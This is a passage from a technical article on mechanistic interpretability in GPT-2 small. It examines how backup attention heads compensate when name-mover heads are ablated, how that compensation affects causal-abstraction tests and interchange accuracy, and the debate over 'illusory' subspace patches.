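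Adding the first eight heads in the co-ablation ranking improves the circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* applied a version of the completeness criterion, comparing how much the logit difference falls in the circuit and in the full model when the name movers are removed. The two falls differed by 0.47 without backups, 0.30 with the documented backups, 0.24 with the eight top-ranked heads, and 0.50 with eight random heads.

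The evidence that these heads do the same job as the documented backups is mixed. Removing them along with the name movers gave a logit difference 0.99 away from the result of removing the documented backups. For random heads, the gap was 1.24. This 0.25 improvement is small relative to the intact model's logit difference of 2.57. The full distribution of predictions matched better, with a divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads.

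### Backups that do not grow

The eight documented backups count as the right answers in this test, but later measurements cast doubt on some of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of noising each backup, both before and after ablating the three name movers. The change in this effect is the cross-interaction (xINT) between that head and the name movers as a group, and it should be positive for a backup.

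| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | NIE, intact model | NIE, name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
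| L9H7 | Writes against the second "John" | +0.34 | +0.36 | +0.03 |
| L11H2 | Copies the first "John" | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers hardly change after the ablation. L10H2 fits the description of a backup far better, because its effect becomes about six times as large. L11H2 changes most, lowering the logit difference before the ablation and raising it afterward.

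The two studies agree closely on the group as a whole. The eight effects in the table sum to 0.45 before the ablation and 1.51 after it, a rise of 1.06. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found a rise of 1.11 in the backups' direct contributions. The close match may be partly luck, because the two quantities are different and the effects of single heads need not add up. Still, both studies find that the model compensates, though they disagree about which heads respond.

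More than half of the rise in the table comes from L11H2, and much of that head's change is reduced opposition. The replacement prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so a head that only opposed the name movers' preference for "Mary" should have moved to about zero. Reduced opposition could explain 0.36 of L11H2's change of 0.60, and the other 0.24 is new support. L10H7, the negative name mover, rose from $-1.25$ to $+0.27$, more than the combined rise of all eight backups. In this circuit, reduced opposition therefore seems to account for at least as much of the compensation as takeover does, although takeover does occur in heads such as L10H2.

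### Why the results may differ

L9H0 is in the same layer as L9H9 and L9H6 and comes before L10H0, so its output cannot change when a researcher removes those heads. Its effect on the logits can still change slightly if later layers process the same output differently. L9H0 may be a parallel copy of a name mover, but it does not take over after a removal, and neither does L9H7.

L10H10 and L10H1 could have responded to the two name movers in layer 9, but their effects did not grow. One explanation is that Wang and colleagues' selection method did not require growth. Their threshold was two per cent of the original logit difference, or about 0.07, and both heads already have effects of 0.11 in the intact model, so they could have passed without any increase. This comparison is approximate, because the threshold applied to direct effects and the table gives total effects.

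The studies also replaced the name movers' outputs with different values and looked for different kinds of change.

| Study | Replacement for the name movers | Prompts | What identifies a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average over prompts with three unrelated names, within each template | 15 templates | A direct effect of more than 2% on the logit difference after the removal |
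| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Zero | 96 prompts from one template | Growth in the size of the head's effect on all the logits |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Output on one prompt with three unrelated names | 1,000 pairs from the templates of the original study | Growth in the head's signed effect on the logit difference |

The replacement might matter because a name mover set to zero writes nothing, while one that receives its output from another prompt may still write an irrelevant name. Rushing and Nanda hypothesize that copying a name also leaves a signal that the task is done. If so, later heads would respond when the name mover is set to zero but might stay inactive after the swap. This would explain why L10H10 and L10H1 show no growth in the swap experiment, but nobody has tested this explanation.

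*Conditional Co-Ablation* found the backups about equally well with replacement values other than zero, so zero ablation probably does not explain its overall result. However, those values came from all positions of Mary and John prompts, and most of these positions do not precede a name. The values might therefore remove the "task done" signal just as zero does.

Wang and colleagues also treat a head at one token position as the unit to remove, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace a head's output at every position in their group knockouts. Replacing it everywhere also changes the residual stream at earlier tokens, which heads in layers 10 and 11 can read. Their response could then come from those changes rather than from the missing name at the last position.

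The metrics can give different results for the same behaviour. L11H2's effect on the logit difference goes from $-0.36$ to $+0.24$, so its signed effect grows by 0.60 while its magnitude shrinks. If the co-ablation score used only the logit difference, it would rank L11H2 below a head that never changed. The score actually uses all the logits, so the ranking could differ, but a change of sign still counts for less than in a signed measure.

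A signed total effect can also hide a response. Suppose L10H10 copies "Mary" more strongly after the removal, but heads in layer 11 now compensate more for the loss of L10H10. Ablating L10H10 would then lower the logit difference no more than before, even though its contribution had grown. The cross-interaction of about zero therefore shows that the model did not come to depend more on L10H10, but L10H10's output may still have changed.

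Which backup heads respond also depends on how many name movers are ablated. L10H10's effect grew by 0.05 when only L9H9, the strongest name mover, was ablated, but did not grow when all three were. L11H2's effect grew by only 0.01 after the loss of L9H9 alone, but by 0.60 after the loss of all three, the largest response in the table.

### A like-for-like rerun

To settle the conflict, a single study would have to remove the same three name movers on the same prompts, at the last position only, using each of the three replacements in turn. For each backup and negative name mover, it would measure the direct contribution and the signed ablation effect before and after the removal, and the loss from freezing that head alone. It would repeat these measurements with the normalisation divisor free and frozen, and keep the results for each prompt.

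The three measurements would distinguish between the explanations for L10H10 and L10H1. If their direct contributions grow after zero ablation but not after a swap, the heads are responding to the absence of any copied name. If the contributions grow under every replacement while the ablation effects stay the same, later heads are offsetting the increase. If nothing grows under any replacement, the two heads were ordinary contributors that passed a 2% threshold, and they should be removed from the list of backups. L9H0 and L9H7 would serve as controls, because freezing either must have exactly zero effect.

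The experiment would also need to test intermediate strengths of the name movers' signal, since removing the signal completely cannot show whether L10H2 responds gradually. Computing power is not an obstacle, since *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that scoring every head in GPT-2 small before and after a removal, on 48 prompts, took less than six seconds on one graphics processor.

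## What compensation does to a high-level causal model

Researchers usually want to know what the network computes as well as which heads matter. Compensation can make a high-level model of that computation fail interchange tests. The researcher then has to work out why the model failed and how to repair it.

### Mediation as a chain of three variables

Geiger and colleagues treat the component as the mediator and call it complete if its indirect effect equals the total effect for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. In the notation used earlier, $Y(x, M(x')) = Y(x')$, so giving the mediator its value under $x'$ changes the output exactly as switching the input to $x'$ would. They point out that this is equivalent to requiring that a high-level model with only the input, the mediator and the output as variables form the chain $X \to M \to Y$, with no arrow directly from $X$ to $Y$.

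The whole residual stream after a given layer, taken at every token position, is trivially a complete mediator because it is the only input to later layers. A single head may not be complete, since the stream also carries information past it. The chain holds for a head only if the information that bypasses it does not affect the output on the prompts under study.

A backup is enough to invalidate the chain, even if the high-level model leaves the backup out. Causal abstraction allows a researcher to drop a variable through marginalisation, which preserves the variable's influence by connecting its causes directly to its effects. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers. Two of its hidden units carry the difference between the numbers, and a third carries their sum. When they drop the third unit, the formula for the output has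 to include the two inputs. Similarly, a backup that reads the input and writes to the output becomes an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ when dropped. The chain is then wrong, although $M$ may carry exactly the information that the high-level model assigns to it.

### Interchange accuracy when two units copy one bit

For example, suppose a network's input $X$ is a bit, the units $M$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is $M$ OR $B$. A researcher proposes the chain, in which the output copies $M$. To test it, the researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces $M$ with its value on a source input, and checks whether the output equals the source bit, as the chain predicts. The last column shows the same test on a network that outputs $B$ regardless of $M$.

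| Base | Source | Prediction | Output of $M$ OR $B$ | Output if $M$ is unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Interchange accuracy, the share of swaps whose outcome the high-level model predicts, is 75% for the OR network and 50% for the network that never reads $M$. In the OR network, the prediction fails only when a 0 replaces a 1, because $B$ still holds its 1. A researcher who tested only swaps from 0 to 1 would therefore accept the chain. In the network that never reads $M$, the prediction fails in both directions. Swapping $M$ and $B$ together raises the OR network's interchange accuracy to 100%.

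The direction of the failures is more informative than the percentage, which depends on the choice of pairs. In two of the four rows the base and source are the same, so the prediction cannot fail. Without those rows, the accuracy would be 50% for the OR network and 0% for the one that ignores $M$. If the bit were 1 on 90% of prompts and the researcher drew base and source independently, the accuracies would be 91% and 82%, and both networks might seem to fit the chain well. Geiger and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining accuracy as an average over a chosen distribution of interventions. They note that Beckers and colleagues (2019) use the worst case instead. By that standard, the OR network fails as badly as the one that ignores $M$.

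Three more networks show that the failures don't always reveal the cause. In the standby network, $B$ is 1 only if the input is 1 and $M$ is 0. In the gradual takeover, $B$ equals $X - M$ and the output is the sum of $M$ and $B$. In the AND network, $M$ and $B$ both copy the input bit, and the output is 1 only if both are 1. The "frozen" column gives the results of repeating the swap of $M$ while holding $B$ at its value on the base input.

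| Network | Swap $M$ | Failing swaps | Swap $M$, $B$ frozen | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, OR | 75% | 1 replaced by 0 | 75% | 100% |
| Standby | 75% | 1 replaced by 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Gradual takeover | 50% | Both directions | 100% | 100% |
| Two copies, AND | 75% | 0 replaced by 1 | 75% | 100% |
| $M$ unread | 50% | Both directions | 50% | 100% |

If the test fails in only one direction, the network has redundancy, rather than depending on $M$ or leaving it unread. But when $B$ takes over gradually, the test fails in both directions, because $B$ cancels a restored signal as readily as it replaces a missing one. An unread $M$ gives the same result, and only freezing $B$ distinguishes the two networks. Freezing also distinguishes the standby from the two parallel copies, which have no response to block.

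The last column is 100% in every row, including the one where $M$ does nothing, so a perfect score for a pair of components does not show that both contribute. To show that, the researcher also has to swap each one alone, freezing the other if it comes later.

### Repairing the high-level model

The easiest repair is to merge $M$ and $B$ into one variable. In the theory, the merged variable depends on everything that fed either component and determines everything that either one fed. The two-copy network then fits the chain perfectly, with the pair as the mediator. But the high-level model can't predict what happens when a researcher removes only $M$. Geiger and colleagues match a low-level intervention with a high-level one only if the low-level intervention sets all the components assigned to a variable, so removing half of a merged variable has no high-level counterpart.

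Sometimes several components have to be merged into one high-level variable. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal in GPT-2 small that records whether the repeated name came first or second. In layer 8, where this signal mostly emerges, interchange accuracy was about 0% for every individual head but about 48% for the attention layer's combined output. Heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as the important ones, stayed below 20% even together. A high-level variable assigned to one head would therefore have failed where a variable assigned to the group partly succeeds. These figures don't show that the heads back each other up, because a single head's share of the signal may be too small to change the answer.

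Merging also has no natural stopping point. Each new backup could be added to the merged variable until that variable includes the whole residual stream and the chain is true of any transformer. If the merged components are in different layers, the high-level model may contain a loop. Suppose $M$ feeds a third component $N$, $N$ feeds $B$, and $N$ has a variable of its own. The merged variable and $N$'s variable then depend on each other. Geiger and colleagues accept such loops, but a model with loops is harder to read as a sequence of steps.

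A second option is to keep the components separate in the high-level model. For the OR network, the model would have one variable for $M$, another for $B$, and a rule that the output is 1 if either is. This model predicts the result of swapping either component or both. If $B$ is a standby, the model also needs an arrow from $M$ to $B$, because $B$ responds to $M$'s absence. But with ten components that might replace one another, a researcher would have 1,023 different sets to swap, and a model that lists every partial response in a real network would soon be almost as complicated as the network.

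A simpler version of the second path drops $B$ but keeps the arrow that marginalisation creates, so the output rule becomes $M$ OR $X$. This rule predicts the result of every swap of $M$ in both the two-copy and the standby network, but it doesn't identify which component compensates or whether that component was active beforehand. It suits someone who needs to know how much $M$ matters but doesn't need a full list of backups.

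The researcher could instead keep the chain and claim only that it describes the intact model, but taken literally, this claim is very weak. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and source are always the same input, interchange accuracy measures only how well the chain predicts the network's ordinary outputs. The chain through $M$ would then score 100% on the network that never reads $M$, so the researcher could not use the claim to distinguish a failed pathway from a compensated one.

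A stronger claim about the intact model is that the chain still holds when $M$ is swapped and any backup that would respond to the swap is frozen. The chain passes this test when the backup is a standby, but fails when there are parallel copies or the component is unread. The test seems the best choice for explaining ordinary behaviour when the compensation is a response to damage. It is a poor choice for predicting what a model will do after someone edits it, because a real edit leaves the backup free to respond.

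Whether the network computes the original chain depends partly on what it means to implement a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after redefining the system's variables. By that standard, a network with two copies implements the chain through the two copies together, but not the chain through $M$.

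### Which component is responsible

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the original component or its replacement is responsible for the output. The question resembles two old puzzles about causation. In overdetermination, two causes both act and either alone would have produced the effect, as in the OR network. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and stops another from acting, as in the standby network.

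Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers assume a counterfactual theory of causation, in which a component is a cause if changing it changes the output. This theory misses causes that are each sufficient alone. On an input of 1, removing $M$ does not change the output of either network, so $M$ is not a cause under this theory. This describes the standby network poorly, since $M$ is its only active unit.

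The 2015 version of computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of actual causation gives different results for the two puzzles. Under this definition, a candidate counts as a cause if the effect would have disappeared without it while some chosen set of other variables stayed at their actual values. In the standby network, $B$ was actually 0. If we hold it there and remove $M$, the output falls to 0, so $M$ caused the output. This is the same experiment as freezing the backup. In the OR network, $B$ was actually 1, so holding it there preserves the output and $M$ alone does not count as a cause. Only the two units together do, which makes $M$ part of a joint cause.

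On this definition, McGrath and colleagues' question has a different answer for each run. The original component is responsible in the intact run. After a removal, the standby is responsible, because it is active and the output depends on it. These answers don't conflict, because the two runs are separate events. For parallel copies, a measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern divides responsibility. It assigns a component $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of other changes needed before the output depends on that component. Each of two copies then has a responsibility of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and each of ten copies has $\tfrac{1}{10}$.

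The definition doesn't distinguish a compensating component that took over from one that stopped opposing, because freezing either kind makes the upstream component a cause. It also applies only to events that either happen or don't, such as a preference for "Mary". GPT-2 small still favours "Mary" on average after a researcher removes the name-copying heads and freezes their documented backups, so this test alone would not make the heads the cause of that preference, even though they contributed to its size. When components each add a little to a logit, measuring each one's contribution is usually more useful than asking which one caused the answer.

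Mueller also argues that counterfactual dependence in networks is generally not transitive. When a counterweight fully cancels $M$, the counterweight depends on $M$ and the output depends on the counterweight, but the output does not depend on $M$. A researcher who built a causal graph one connection at a time would find an unbroken path from $M$ to the output and wrongly expect removing $M$ to change the output. Researchers therefore need to test whole paths in a high-level model as well as each connection.

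### Patches that succeed through an unused pathway

Compensation makes a correct hypothesis score too low. An incorrect hypothesis can also score too high when a patch produces the predicted output through a part of the network that normally does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when researchers patch a direction inside a component and leave the rest unchanged.

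If $a$ and $a'$ are a component's activations on the base and source inputs, and $v$ is a vector of length one, patching along $v$ gives

$$a + \big(v^{\top}a' - v^{\top}a\big)\, v .$$

The patch can change the output only if the activations differ along $v$ and later parts of the network respond to $v$. Makelov and colleagues observed that two unrelated directions can each meet one of these conditions. The first varies with the input, but later parts of the network don't respond to it. The second is dormant, meaning that it never varies but would affect the output if it did. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the first to change the activations along the second, which changes the output.

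Their smallest example is a linear network that copies a number. An input $x$ gives the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the signal passes through the third unit. Patching that unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the sum of the first two units instead changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Interchange accuracy would therefore be perfect for this direction, even though the first unit has no effect on the output and the second is zero for every input.

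#### The direction in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small. This MLP lies between the heads that signal the position of the repeated name and the heads that copy the other name, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to learn a direction along which patching produces the output the high-level model predicts. They patched only between prompts with the two names in opposite order, to make the model prefer the wrong name. The "part that is read" excludes whatever later weights would ignore.

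| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Part of that direction that is read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part of that direction that is read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model give the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the part of that direction that nothing reads eliminated most of the effect. In the same test, the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction created a route for the name-position signal, and that the residual-stream direction faithfully represents that signal.

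The first two rows also fit compensation inside the component. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry the signal and normally cancel each other. Patching one would leave the other at its old value, just as freezing a counterweight does. They think this is unlikely as a general explanation because their results suggest that almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

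#### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu and colleagues reject the label. In their view, these directions are discoveries about how a network represents information, and the activations that inputs produce have no reason to avoid directions that later weights ignore. They also apply Makelov and colleagues' test to the third unit of the toy network, which undoubtedly carries the signal. The part of its direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this vector from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct answer.

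That calculation depends on the length of the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which is about 0.45, whereas the patching formula requires a length of one. Rescaling the vector to length one gives an output of 5, with nothing lost, although Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. Their broader criticism of the toy test still holds, because the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The output weights are sensitive to only one direction, so patching it replaces everything that affects the output, whatever direction the researcher started from. This problem is specific to such a small network. The MLP in GPT-2 small writes to 768 dimensions, and there the test did separate the two learned directions.

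Wu and colleagues' second objection concerns the size of the effect. They reproduced the two main accuracies, about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, and regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They argue that a percentage fall in the logit difference can mislead. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their original paper, arguing that several components usually carry the same signal and that three that each removed half of the logit difference would reliably change the answer. The logit difference is the better measure for research on compensation, because interchange accuracy does not change until an effect is large enough to reverse the answer. But accuracy is the right measure for deciding whether the MLP direction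 by itself supports a high-level model, and it clearly does not.

The deepest disagreement is about the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the toy network the difference between a faithful direction and a dormant one is artificial. In rotated coordinates, the same network computes $x - x + x$, and the "illusory" direction carries one of the positive copies of $x$. Whether the network contains a compensating term therefore depends on the coordinates. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. Because the architecture defines whole heads and layers, this ambiguity affects claims about directions inside a component but not claims that one head or layer compensates for another.

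Geiger, Harding and Icard report a proof by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that, under mild conditions, some way of redrawing the variables makes any algorithm an abstraction of any network that solves the task. A researcher whose chain fails because of a backup could therefore search for new variables until the chain passed. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. They criticise another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, on factual recall, which learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found this way may only force one particular answer. A dormant pathway might still pass Wu and colleagues' test if it generalised, so a researcher should also patch the whole component and check whether the direction's effect depends on a part of it that nothing downstream reads.
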